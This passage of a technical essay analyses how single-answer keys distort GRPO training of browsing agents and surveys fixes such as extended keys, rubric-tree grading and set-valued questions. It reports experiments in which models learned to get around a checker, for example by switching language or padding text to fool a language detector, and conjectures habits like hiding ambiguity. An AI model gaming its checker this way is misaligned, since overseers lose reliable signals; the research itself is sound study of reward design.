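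Keeping only the rollouts that give the rewarded answer makes underconstrained questions rarer in the fine-tuning data. If 28% of the questions have two answers that are equally easy to find, and all the questions are equally hard, only about 16% of the kept rollouts come from those questions. Fine-tuning also doesn't train the policy against the discarded rollouts, so at this stage they mainly waste computation.

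The remaining rollouts have a less visible problem. Each one stops at the answer in the key, even though the web supports another answer equally well. The evidence doesn't favour either answer, so the policy can learn only that the search stopped there, not a reason for the choice.

WebSailor's way of preparing these examples could hide the problem further. Li and colleagues delete the stronger model's original thoughts, which they consider too wordy, and use another model to write a short justification for each step. They give that model the action that came next and its result, so at the last step it writes a justification for an answer the first model already chose. If the original thoughts included a second song that also fit, the new ones may leave it out. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

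### Eight rollouts in GRPO

In GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, the policy attempts the same question several times. The algorithm then gives each rollout in the group an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the thoughts and tool calls in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The update leaves out the text that the tools return, because the policy didn't write it.

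If two of eight rollouts on an underconstrained question end in the keyed answer, four in another valid answer and two in a wrong answer, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage if only the key earns a reward | Advantage if every valid answer does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyed | 2 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| Rival | 4 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | 2 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

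When the answer key lists only one answer, the four rollouts that found another valid answer get the same advantage as the two that got the answer wrong. WebSailor's small reward for correct formatting doesn't change this. If all eight rollouts are properly formatted, those that match the key get a reward of 1.0 and the rest get 0.1, and the formula gives the same advantages as it would without the formatting reward.

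When a rollout reaches a valid but unrewarded answer, training makes only some of its steps less likely. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all eight rollouts begin with the same search, the effects on that search cancel out. Only steps that differ between rollouts become more or less likely. Suppose the six rollouts with valid answers all checked the last clue and the two with wrong answers didn't. The average advantage is +0.19 for the six and −0.58 for the two. Training still favours the check, but the difference is 0.77, compared with 2.31 if every valid answer were rewarded.

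In a group of only eight rollouts, luck can lead training to favor a careless guess over careful work. If seven careful rollouts reach valid answers that aren't in the answer key and one careless guess matches the key, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each careful rollout gets −0.38.

### Groups with no signal, and DUPO

If no rollout in a group matches the answer key, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. The policy therefore learns nothing from a group with six valid answers that differ from the key and two wrong ones, although it could have learned from that group if the judge had accepted the valid answers.

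The chance that no rollout matches the answer key rises with the number of valid answers. If the policy always finds a valid answer and is equally likely to find each one, the chance that all eight rollouts miss the key is 4% with three valid answers, 43% with ten and 85% with fifty. Questions with dozens of valid answers therefore mostly waste computation. Questions with two or three are more likely to give advantages that penalize good research.

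DAPO, an earlier algorithm, drops groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward and runs new questions until the batch is full. This is slow when every rollout needs many tool calls. WebSailor's DUPO (Duplicating Sampling Policy Optimization) instead fills the gaps by copying randomly chosen groups with varied rewards from the same batch. Li and colleagues report that this is two to three times as fast.

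DUPO may therefore repeat underconstrained questions, because a question with two equally findable answers gives mixed results even if the policy always finds one of them. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and Li and colleagues don't report measuring it. The effect depends on how strong the policy is:

| Chance that a rollout finds a valid answer | Chance of a mixed group, one valid answer | Chance of a mixed group, two valid answers |
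| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 57% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 34% | 99% |

A question with two valid answers is more likely than an equally hard question with one valid answer to produce a group with both rewarded and unrewarded attempts, but only when the policy finds a valid answer more than two thirds of the time. The problem would therefore grow as the policy improves.

DUPO picks which mixed groups to copy at random, so on average copying gives each one more weight without raising the share that come from underconstrained questions. If 24 of the 64 groups in a batch have uniform rewards, the other 40 each count 1.6 times on average. The copies contain the same rollouts, so a careless guess that happened to match the answer key can count twice. Fresh rollouts on the same question might have evened out that luck.

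### Why careful checking earns less

The clue-checking example generalizes. Suppose a careful search ends in a valid answer with probability v, and a careless one with a lower probability w. The question has k valid answers, and both kinds of search are equally likely to end in any of them. Their expected rewards are v/k and w/k, so the reward for being careful is

(v − w) / k.

If v is 60% and w is 30%, careful search earns 0.3 more reward on a question with one valid answer, but only 0.1 more on a question with three.

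Careful search's advantage in expected reward shrinks but stays positive if rejecting the other valid answers reduces the reward for careful and careless search by the same proportion. The advantage can reverse only if careless search's valid answers match the key more often. For example, the keyed answer might be the first search result. A careless agent would accept it, while a careful one would read on, find two other valid answers and choose among the three. Suppose careless search finds a valid answer 30% of the time and 80% of those match the key, while careful search finds one 60% of the time and a third of those match. Their expected rewards are then 0.24 and 0.20.

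This assumes that the reward depends only on the answer. A penalty for long rollouts could also reverse the difference. If the penalty for the extra searching were 0.15, careful search would still earn 0.15 more reward on the question with one valid answer, but 0.05 less on the question with three. WebSailor's reward has no such penalty.

The factor 1/k is a special case of a more general result. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of training with faulty rewards. If a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, the expected learning signal shrinks by the factor

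J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

A judge that accepts only one of k equally common valid answers, and no wrong ones, has a false positive rate of 0 and a false negative rate of 1 − 1/k, so J is 1/k.

Gupta and Joshi also point out that the error rates depend on what the designer wants to reward. If the aim is careful research, a careless search that matches the answer key counts as a false positive. In the example with three valid answers, careless search is rewarded 10% of the time and careful search goes unrewarded 80% of the time. J is therefore 0.1, which equals the difference in expected reward between the two.

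The factor J is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is smaller when rewards are rare, and this offsets part of the reduction. Suppose half of the rollouts search carefully and half carelessly. In a large group, the average advantage of careful over careless search is 0.60 with one valid answer and 0.28 with three. The advantage therefore falls to slightly less than half, whereas it would fall to a third without the division.

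Normalization doesn't always help. If careful search finds a valid answer 98% of the time and careless search 92%, having three valid answers cuts the difference in advantage to 16% of its original size. When normalization does enlarge the signal, it enlarges the random differences between rollouts by the same factor. In the first example, the policy would need about 4.6 times as many rollouts to learn the same preference just as reliably.

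In GRPO, a trainer can't compensate for a question having three valid answers by tripling the reward for the one in the key. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when there are only two possible rewards, multiplying both by a positive constant leaves the normalized advantages practically unchanged.

### Random and systematic false negatives

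An answer key with one entry always accepts that answer and always rejects the other valid ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error systematic if it depends on the particular question and response, as these rejections do. A judge that rejected every valid answer with the same fixed probability would instead produce random false negatives. A policy may learn to avoid systematic errors, but it can't avoid random ones.

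If a pipeline picks its answer key arbitrarily from several similar entities, and the policy sees each question only once, rejecting the other valid answers has much the same effect as random noise. But if the keyed answers tend to share a trait, such as having a Wikipedia page, or if the same questions repeat during training, the policy can learn to match the key more often without doing better research.

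In Cai and colleagues' mathematical analysis, the expected update has two parts when the judge's errors depend on more than whether the answer is right. The first is the useful signal, reduced as before. The second is a covariance between the errors and the policy's choices, which pushes the policy towards whatever the accepted answers have in common.

#### Rejecting right answers in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They made the checker reject some right answers. The systematic errors depended on whether a response contained a LaTeX mark that opens a formula. Each model trained on 32,000 different sums, with four rollouts per sum, and then answered 500 new ones.

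| Right answers that the checker rejected | Qwen3-1.7B score (%) | OLMo3-7B score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| 20%, at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| 50%, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Those with the formula mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Those without the formula mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that both kinds of false negative delay learning but lead to similar final performance. That is true of Qwen, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its right answers at random, and 8.9 points when the checker rejected right answers without the mark. Scores varied modestly across repeats of the main experiments, so chance may explain part of these losses.

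In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all the correct answers were in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models improved at arithmetic once they had learned to get around the checker.

False positives lowered scores far more than false negatives did. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the Qwen model's score fell to 0.6% and OLMo's to 2.0%. An incomplete answer key mainly causes false negatives, the milder problem in these experiments.

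The models didn't learn to exploit the "python" trick when it worked only half the time. In that arithmetic experiment, a correct solution always earned a reward, so it was a better option than the trick. The result therefore doesn't show that occasional lucky guesses are harmless in browsing. When a question has several valid answers, careful research often earns no reward, so training favors it less strongly over a careless search that sometimes matches the answer key.

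#### Errors within and across groups

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied how verifier errors were spread among rollouts. They trained models on 374 short Python tasks, with a group of 16 rollouts per task, and tested them on 90 more. Unit tests, which run a program and check its output, provided the reward. In one condition, they reversed the test results of a whole group 10% of the time. In another, they reversed each rollout's results separately, also 10% of the time.

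| Noise during training | Qwen3 8B, final score | GLM4 9B, final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| 10% of whole groups reversed | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| 10% of single rollouts reversed | 0.863 | 0.835 |

Reversing the rewards for a whole group changes the sign of all its advantages. At a noise rate p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the original, so training still moves in the right direction on average if p is below 50%. Reversing the rewards for single rollouts changes how they compare with the rest of the group.

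An incomplete answer key also affects only some rollouts in a group, wrongly rejecting those that end in a valid answer the key omits. The condition that reverses the rewards of single rollouts is therefore the closer comparison, although it also rewards some failed programs. Each score for that condition comes from only one or two training runs.

Whole-group noise did little harm until it was frequent. The Qwen model's average peak score was 0.900 without noise, 0.896 at 20% noise, 0.880 at 30%, 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. Plesner and colleagues caution that these results don't establish a general level of noise that training can tolerate.

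One of their other runs resembles training on questions where no rollout matches the key. The team set the false negative rate to 50% and the false positive rate to 5%, again for whole groups. This gave every rollout the same test result in half of the groups. The model still reached a peak score of 0.896, so losing half of the groups apparently did little harm. However, this was a single run, and a penalty for missing code blocks could still provide some signal in those groups.

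#### A case where training made the model worse

Cai and colleagues got a much worse result when the checker's errors depended on the response. They trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers. The checker rejected 5% of right answers in low-risk formats and 45% in high-risk ones, such as decimals. It always gave identical responses to the same problem the same verdict.

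The model's average score on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after. J was 0.75 for the low-risk formats and 0.35 for the high-risk ones. If the errors had been random, positive values like these should have meant slower learning rather than a decline. Correcting the updates for the estimated error rates raised the score to 31.2% with one method and 31.9% with another. The checker also made false positives, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from false negatives.

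Real checkers also reject some right answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, a study by Xu and colleagues raised a model's final mathematics score from 51.8 to 54.5 by recovering right answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Cai and colleagues used a small language model to recheck rejected answers, but without a further correction, this lowered the average score of three of their four models, probably because the small model also accepted some wrong answers. Anyone who uses a model to recognize rival answers runs the same risk.

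### From arithmetic and code to browsing

These experiments most directly show that false negatives can slow learning without stopping it. The effect is likely to be larger in browsing, for several reasons.

In the arithmetic experiments, a model could avoid a false negative by writing the same correct answer in another form. To do the same, a browsing agent has to name a different entity, and nothing in the question shows which one is in the answer key. On a new question, the policy can only guess from the kinds of answers that keys usually contain.

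An answer key that lists only one valid answer rejects the others every time the question comes up, so more training on that question doesn't average the error out. Plesner and colleagues instead drew new noise each time a task came up, so a correct program that was wrongly failed could pass the next time. They state that this doesn't model errors that a checker makes every time.

Browsing agents also have fewer training steps to recover from a delay. Egashira and colleagues trained for 500 steps, while Li and colleagues limited WebSailor's reinforcement learning to 50 steps because its rollouts were slow. A delay that disappears over 500 steps could still lower the score after 50. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that random errors can reduce final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

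Each grading mistake also affects more of the policy's behaviour, because a WebSailor rollout can contain up to 30 tool calls that all share one advantage. If the rollout ends in a valid answer other than the rewarded one, a good search near the beginning may become less likely along with the final answer.

The size of the effect probably depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the test, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. WebSailor is built on Qwen, so these results may apply better to it than to agents built on other models.

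Zhang and colleagues compared search agents trained with one accepted answer per question to agents trained with several. Gupta and Joshi's claim that nobody has yet studied faulty verification of agents in training is therefore too strong if it includes search agents. But the questions Zhang and colleagues used were not deliberately vague, and the experiments in mathematics and code can't show which habits a browsing agent would pick up.

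### Habits the policy might pick up

Policies learn more slowly and reach lower final scores when only one valid answer is rewarded, but these effects were measured in mathematics and code, not browsing. Browsing agents could plausibly develop four more specific habits, though these are conjectures.

If a question comes up repeatedly, the policy might learn to link its wording to the keyed answer and do less research. Related questions could have a similar effect. *REDSearcher* takes several questions from each graph, which saves work but means the same entities can appear in many of them. The arithmetic experiments don't test for this kind of memorization, because each model trained on every sum only once. WebSailor's short reinforcement learning phase also gives its policy little time to memorize answers.

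The policy might favour entities that resemble the keyed answers. *REDSearcher* starts its graphs from Wikipedia pages about concrete entities and leaves out very short and very long pages. If the final answers share these traits, a policy could learn to choose an entity with a medium-length Wikipedia page over one that appears only in a local newspaper. This would raise its score on questions from the same pipeline, but a user's question may well be about the entity in the newspaper. The closest measured behaviour is the Qwen model's switch to Chinese, in which the model learned arithmetic and also learned what the checker accepted.

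The policy might learn to stop searching too early. Once an agent has found an entity that meets every clue, further searching can reveal other valid answers but not which one is in the answer key. If the agent then chooses at random, it matches the key no more often than if it had stopped, so the extra search only uses up tool calls and space in its context window. On a question with one valid answer, however, more checking can expose a mistake.

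The available evidence doesn't support this third conjecture. Li and colleagues found that the number of tool calls stayed high and stable throughout WebSailor's reinforcement learning. The trained agent also often checked an initial finding against other sources, even on questions that looked simple. However, the agent may have learned to keep searching from its fine-tuning examples, which all had more than five tool calls. The number of calls also doesn't show whether the agent was looking for rival answers or for more support for its first candidate.

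Finally, the policy might learn not to report ambiguity. *REDSearcher* says that an answer should make its uncertainty explicit when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting, but a reward based only on the answer key gives no credit for this. If an agent correctly replies that two songs fit the description, a strict judge may reject the reply because it doesn't commit to one. A lenient judge may accept it because one of the songs is in the key, but would then also accept a reply that pairs that song with a wrong one.

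The argument that training produces this last habit is the most direct, because it doesn't depend on repeated questions or on a pattern among the answer keys. But without a count of how often agents mention a second valid answer before and after training, it is still a conjecture too.

### Agents trained on such questions still improved

WebSailor worked even though some of its training questions had more than one valid answer, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that such questions do serious harm. Li and colleagues report that their 32B model scored 10.5% on BrowseComp and 25.5% on BrowseComp-ZH. WebDancer-32B, an agent of the same size trained on much easier questions, scored 2.5% and 14.1%. Even WebSailor's 7B model scored 6.7% on BrowseComp.

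Reinforcement learning improved the fine-tuned WebSailor models on all four main tests, with the largest gains on the two BrowseComp sets. If failing to reward other valid answers had made the rewards mostly misleading, this training should have lowered the scores or left them unchanged.

The reward calculation helps explain the improvement, because it shows that a training set can contain many faulty questions and still favour careful research overall. If 28% of the questions have three equally findable answers and the rest have one, the average reward for careful search is 81% of what it would be if every question had one answer. If difficulty filters raised the underconstrained share to 58%, as in the earlier hypothetical example, it would still be 61%.

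These scores don't show how much better the agent would have been without the faulty questions. WebSailor and WebDancer differ in their training methods and in the difficulty and structure of their training questions, and Li and colleagues didn't train a second agent on the same questions with the underconstrained ones removed. In the nearest comparison, Zhu and colleagues trained with and without their search for counterexamples and found only small changes. That test seems to have covered only fine-tuning, where rival answers should do the least harm.

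BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH also grade against a single key, so they would miss some of the conjectured habits too. An agent that had learned to favour typical keyed answers could even gain points if the tests' answers had similar traits. WebSailor's scores are good evidence that training made it better at finding keyed answers, but they provide little information about what it does when a question has two valid answers.

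## Repairing a question or rewarding several answers

A team that finds another valid answer to a question can drop the question, rewrite it to rule that answer out, add the answer to the key, ask for every valid answer, or grade answers against the clues instead of a key.

| Choice | Main cost | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the question | The work already spent on writing and checking it | Replacements are cheap, or the question has many rivals |
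| Add or sharpen a clue | Another search for rivals, and perhaps an easier question | One fact separates the keyed answer from a few rivals |
| Extend the key | Finding the other valid answers and verifying each one | The question has a handful of valid answers |
| Ask for the whole set | Showing that the stored list is complete | Someone can go through every candidate |
| Grade against the clues | Running a verifier on the agent's answers during training | There are too many valid answers to list, but each clue is easy to check |

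### Dropping or rewriting the question

Dropping a question costs little if a program wrote it. Xia and colleagues' questions cost about one cent each, far less than checking one thoroughly. If 28% of drafts are underconstrained, a team needs about 1.4 drafts for every question it keeps. More is lost when people write the questions, as they did for BrowseComp-ZH.

Rewriting the question saves that work if there are few other valid answers and they differ from the keyed answer in some simple way. A publication year would separate Barbara Hodgson's two books, and the year Teddy played for the team would probably settle which one is meant. The new wording then needs its own search for other valid answers, as with clues added in Marco DeepResearch's loop. If a question has hundreds of valid answers, a clue that rules out all but one may give the answer away, so dropping the question is usually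 better.

### Extending the answer key

A team can instead store several answers and reward an agent for giving any one of them. If a question has three valid answers that are equally easy to find, adding a second answer to the key raises the share of valid answers that earn a reward from one third to two thirds. If it has fifty, adding a second raises the share only from 2% to 4%. The agent should have to give a single answer, because otherwise it could earn the reward by listing every candidate it found.

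Zhang and colleagues built the A²Search pipeline to extend keys automatically. They applied it to 49,938 questions from MuSiQue, 2Wiki and NQ, in four steps:

1. Five search models (ReSearch in two sizes and Search-R1 in three) each attempt every question 16 times. This gives 80 rollouts per question and about 3.99 million in total.
2. A judge removes answers that mean the same as the key. If a model never gives the keyed answer in its 16 rollouts, the pipeline discards all its rollouts on that question. It then removes duplicates, which leaves 208,829 rollouts.
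3. Four verifiers (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini) read each remaining rollout and label its answer supported, partially supported or not supported. Only the search results count as evidence. An answer needs at least three "supported" votes.
4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet groups equivalent answers. The pipeline stores one answer from each group and keeps the others as aliases.

To choose how many votes to require, two of the researchers judged 100 accepted answers at each threshold. The last column below is their agreement rate multiplied by the number of answers kept.

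| "Supported" votes required | Answers kept | Human agreement | Estimated valid answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56,986 | 64% | 36,500 |
| 2 | 36,096 | 79% | 28,500 |
| 3 | 19,529 | 96% | 18,700 |
| 4 | 9,655 | 99% | 9,600 |

Requiring three votes keeps false answers out of the keys but discards about half of the valid answers that received at least one vote. Some of the discarded answers were probably aliases of accepted ones, so the share of distinct valid answers lost may be smaller. The strict threshold seems sensible given the evidence that false positives harm training more than false negatives do, but many of the extended keys are probably still incomplete.

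The filtering step also limits which alternatives the pipeline can find, because it accepts them only from models that also found the keyed answer. The rule is meant to exclude models that cannot solve the question, and it removed 27.4% of all model-question pairs. But a model may miss the keyed answer because an alternative is much easier to find. A model that gives the keyed answer in 5% of its rollouts will miss it in all 16 about 44% of the time, and the pipeline will then discard any alternative the model found.

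For 13.2% of the questions (roughly 6,600), none of the five models found the keyed answer. These questions could not gain an alternative answer and stayed in the training set with their original keys, some of which may be wrong.

### A²Search's reward

Zhang and colleagues used the extended keys to train agents, also called A²Search, that can give several answers in one rollout. The reward depends on AnsF1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's answers that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key that the agent found):

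AnsF1 = 2 × matches / (answers given + answers in the key).

A rollout with at least one match earns

1 − 0.4 × (1 − AnsF1).

A properly formatted rollout with no match earns 0.1, and a badly formatted one earns nothing.

| Answers in the key | Answers the agent gives | AnsF1 | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 correct | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2 correct | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 3 correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
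| 3 | 2 correct, 1 wrong | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 correct, 1 wrong | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 correct, 2 wrong | 0.50 | 0.80 |

When the key lists three valid answers, an agent earns 0.80 for finding any one of them, so the reward no longer treats the other two as failures. A valid answer missing from the key still counts as wrong. An agent earns 0.1 if it gives only that answer and 0.87 if it also gives the keyed answer.

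This reward also encourages hedging. Suppose the key has one answer, and the agent's best candidate matches it with probability q and its second candidate with probability r. Giving only the best candidate earns 0.1 + 0.9q on average. Giving both earns 0.1 + 0.77(q + r), which is more whenever r is greater than about 0.17q, so the agent gains by adding a second answer even if it is only about a fifth as likely to match the key as the first.

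The weight of 0.4 controls this trade-off. By the same calculation, a second answer would be worth giving once its probability reached 8% of the first answer's if the weight were 0.2, and 42% if it were 0.8. When Zhang and colleagues tried both values, the 7B agent quickly learned to list many answers with 0.2 and gave nearly one answer per question with 0.8.

Even at 0.4, some of the extra answers are probably hedges. The 7B agent gave more than one answer to 47% of MuSiQue's test questions, although the pipeline found alternatives for only about 20% of them. On AmbigQA, where people listed an average of 2.1 valid answers per question, it did so for only 23%. MuSiQue is also the multi-hop set on which the agent scored lowest, so the number of answers may reflect its uncertainty as well as the question's ambiguity.

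### The comparison with SinSearch

To test the extended keys, Zhang and colleagues trained a second agent, SinSearch, on the same questions with their original single answers. They compared the two on four multi-hop tests, using exact matching to compute AnsF1:

| Test | A²Search 7B | SinSearch 7B | A²Search 3B | SinSearch 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 49.5 | 45.6 | 42.8 | 37.9 |
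| 2Wiki | 62.3 | 57.6 | 56.2 | 47.3 |
| MuSiQue | 30.1 | 25.4 | 24.2 | 19.5 |
| Bamboogle | 51.7 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 38.4 |
| Average | 48.4 | 44.4 | 43.1 | 35.8 |

A²Search did better on every test at both model sizes. When a language model judged the answers by meaning, A²Search's 7B average was still higher, at 62.7 against 57.5, so the gain doesn't come only from matching the wording of the answer key.

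But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extended answer keys. SinSearch is prompted to give one answer, while A²Search can give up to three, so the output format and the reward changed along with the keys. An agent that can give two answers will sometimes score when an agent limited to one would have chosen the wrong one.

The four tests appear to use one keyed answer per question, so A²Search gets no extra credit for finding another valid answer, and naming one lowers its precision. Its higher scores must come from giving the keyed answer more often, either by searching better or by including it as a second guess.

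Sampling SinSearch several times gives a rough idea of how much the extra answers helped A²Search. With three rollouts per question, SinSearch's average rose to 46.0 at 7B and 37.7 at 3B, which cuts A²Search's lead from 4.0 to 2.4 points at 7B and from 7.3 to 5.4 at 3B. This suggests that making several guesses accounts for part of the gain but not all of it. The comparison is inexact because SinSearch's guesses come from three separate rollouts, while A²Search decides how many answers to give within one.

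The gains also weren't consistently larger on tests with more ambiguous questions. At 3B, A²Search gained 10.9 points on Bamboogle, where 8% of questions had alternative answers, and 4.7 on MuSiQue, where about 20% did. This comparison is weak evidence about what caused the gains, because Bamboogle has just 125 questions and better training signals could improve searching on unambiguous questions too.

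Training two more agents would separate the explanations. One would train on the extended keys but give a single answer, with full reward for any match. The other would train on the single keys but could give up to three answers. If the single-answer agent beat SinSearch, the gain would have to come from the extended keys.

### Using this approach on obfuscated browsing questions

GRPO penalizes valid answers that the key omits, and extended keys address this problem in both browsing and ordinary multi-hop questions. But A²Search's method of finding alternative answers would work less well on obfuscated questions. If a model gives the keyed answer in only 2% of its rollouts for a question, the filtering step would discard all the model's answers to that question 72% of the time. Removing the filter would keep more valid alternatives but send many more wrong answers to the verifiers.

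Browsing rollouts are also much longer. Each rollout on the multi-hop questions took around three tool calls, so 80 rollouts needed about 240 calls per question. GLM-4.5 made 75 calls to find a candidate answer on BrowseComp. At that rate, 80 rollouts would need 6,000 calls per question, not counting verification.

The verifiers would also need different instructions for different types of question. Zhang and colleagues told them to accept an answer that follows one reasonable reading of the question, which works for a question that asks for "the record label" of a musician with several. For an obfuscated question, the verifiers should check the answer against each clue separately, as FineVerify does.

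Training on questions with several accepted answers also transferred poorly between ordinary question sets. The team trained an agent called AbgSearch on 10,036 AmbigQA questions, for which people had written alternative answers. The 7B version scored 47.5 on AmbigQA's test questions, close to A²Search's 48.1, but averaged only 31.1 on the four multi-hop tests. Most of AmbigQA's questions need only one fact, so having good alternative answers did not make up for training on easier questions. A browsing team would probably have to add alternative answers to its own questions rather than rely on A²Search's data.

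### Grading against the clues with rubric trees

If the reward depends on whether an answer meets the clues, a rival answer that meets them earns full credit even if nobody knew about it in advance. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin et al., 2026) describes a family of open research agents trained this way, using a rubric tree for each task. The tree breaks the task's requirements into smaller ones until each leaf is a single condition that a grader can mark true or false. The grader then combines the results, branch by branch, into a score between 0 and 1.

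Claude Sonnet 4.5 creates each task by browsing the web, collecting verifiable constraints, arranging them in a tree and writing a question from the tree. GPT-5 then writes a program that scores answers against the tree. This reverses the usual order, in which a pipeline picks an answer and then looks for clues that fit it. The instructions prohibit a tree from requiring one particular entity when others could also qualify. For example, if a task asks for a major concert arena in New York City, the tree may not require Madison Square Garden.

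The tree also specifies how failures affect the score. If a critical condition fails, the whole branch above it fails. A non-critical condition allows partial credit, which is useful when a task asks for four hotels and the agent finds three. Some branches are sequential, so an agent that identifies the wrong paper gets no credit for naming that paper's last author.

When a browsing question asks for one answer, its clues should generally be critical. In the lighthouse example, the small tower in Chile would then get full credit because it meets every clue, and the 40-metre lighthouse would get none, even though it fails only the height clue. If the clues were non-critical, the 40-metre lighthouse would get most of the credit, and GRPO would push the policy towards that answer in a group with no valid answer.

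Xie and colleagues also reward citations. If s is the tree's score and c is the share of checkable citations that support their claims, the reward is 0.75s + 0.25cs. An answer that meets every condition earns 1 if all its checkable citations support their claims and 0.875 if half do. An answer that scores 0 on the tree earns 0 even if its citations are good, because s multiplies both terms.

#### Dependence on the grader

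How well a rubric tree scores answers depends on the program and the language model that apply it. Xie and colleagues generated 17,000 tasks with checkable answers and kept 5,934 (35%) after refining and verifying the trees and removing faulty programs. Four graduate students examined 50 tasks and found two programs that didn't run and six that made errors in applying the tree. Some programs checked only what the answer claimed, not whether it was true.

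A later audit of 100 tasks used for fine-tuning found far fewer faults. The program matched the tree and the task in 97 cases. In one of the other three, the question left out a condition in the tree, so an agent could satisfy the question as written and still lose credit, a false negative like those a single answer key produces.

But a task entered the fine-tuning set only if the stronger model passed its grader at least once. The model never passed 864 tasks, which Xie and colleagues reserved for reinforcement learning. Any task whose grader rejects every answer would be in that group, so the audit probably understates the share of faulty graders in reinforcement learning.

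The programs' judgments agreed with human ones in 108 of 110 cases, and in the other two the programs accepted a wrong answer. That suggests an overall error rate of about 2%, but the false positive rate depends on how many of the 110 answers were wrong, which the paper doesn't state. If only 20 were wrong, the programs accepted 10% of them.

These errors matter because a single key makes few mistakes on questions with one valid answer. In the earlier example, where 28% of questions have three valid answers, a single key preserves about 81% of the learning signal (J averages 0.81). A replacement grader would do better only if its false positive and false negative rates added up to less than 19%. By the earlier estimate, a valid answer would pass all 13 of FineVerify's checks only about half the time, so requiring a perfect score would be worse than using the single key.

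It may be better to keep the answer key and check the clues only when an answer doesn't match it. Even if the checker missed half of the other valid answers, this would preserve 91% of the signal, minus the checker's false positive rate. This would work better than the key alone if the checker accepted fewer than about 9% of wrong answers. The most likely mistakes are answers that fail only one clue, so a team should test the checker on those before using it in training.

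Grading also takes time. Xie and colleagues report that each evaluation takes about four minutes on average and up to 30 minutes. They run evaluations separately so that training can continue. Checking only the answers that don't match the key would reduce the number of evaluations, though on hard questions most answers would still need one.

#### Rubrics that still require the keyed answer

Grading clues doesn't help with other valid answers if the reward also requires the final answer to match the answer key. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) train agents on Lu and colleagues' obfuscated questions and split each question into single-fact clues. A clue counts if the agent names the entities involved, cites pages that support it, and connects it to the final answer. The intermediate entities don't have to be those used to build the question.

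A rollout earns nothing unless its final answer matches the key. If it matches, the rollout earns 0.7 plus up to 0.3 for the facts it supports, so a careless guess that happens to match earns less than a well-supported answer. Careful research that reaches another valid answer earns nothing, even if it supports every fact.

The results suggest that checking clues is practical on obfuscated questions. With a long context, the 30B agent scored 24.8% on BrowseComp and 33.3% on BrowseComp-ZH, compared with 18.9% and 26.1% for ordinary GRPO. Removing the requirement to match the answer key would directly test the effect of rewarding rival answers, using the existing grader.

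*ARBOR* (2026), another method for training search agents, has a model write rubrics that assess the search process, not the facts in the answer. It measures correctness separately with an F1 score, so its rubrics can reward good searching but cannot establish that a rival answer is valid.

### Asking for the whole set

A question can also ask for every entity that fits, which makes the competing answers part of the correct one. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) presents 900 research prompts, many of which require a complete list. One asks for all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

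A checker can verify every answer to that question because there are only about 200 countries to go through and the prompt names the source and the year. Asking for every lighthouse that fits three vague clues would be much harder to check, because no list contains every lighthouse. A team would still have to show that no lighthouse outside its stored set fits, just as it would have to rule out all other lighthouses to prove that a single answer is unique.

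In Gupta and colleagues' project, three reviewers researched the answer to each prompt without seeing the stored one. The team then compared the results, resolved disagreements and removed ambiguous prompts. *QUEST*, which uses rubric trees, avoids most of this work by limiting tasks to five items and rejecting requests to find everything unless the complete set is known to contain fewer than five.

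A set-valued question also requires the agent to decide when to stop searching. The best agent in Gupta and colleagues' results gave exactly the right answer to 66% of the prompts. On another 10%, it found everything in the answer key but added at least one wrong item. Training on such questions could teach an agent to look for more answers, but that is a different task from finding one hidden entity.

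When a question asks for the whole set of valid answers, an incomplete key lowers a correct agent's score less if the set is large. If ten entities fit and the key lists nine, an agent that returns all ten has an F1 of 0.95. If two fit and the key lists one, an agent that returns both has an F1 of 0.67. Omissions therefore matter most for questions with just two or three valid answers, for which adding a clue or extending the key is usually easier.
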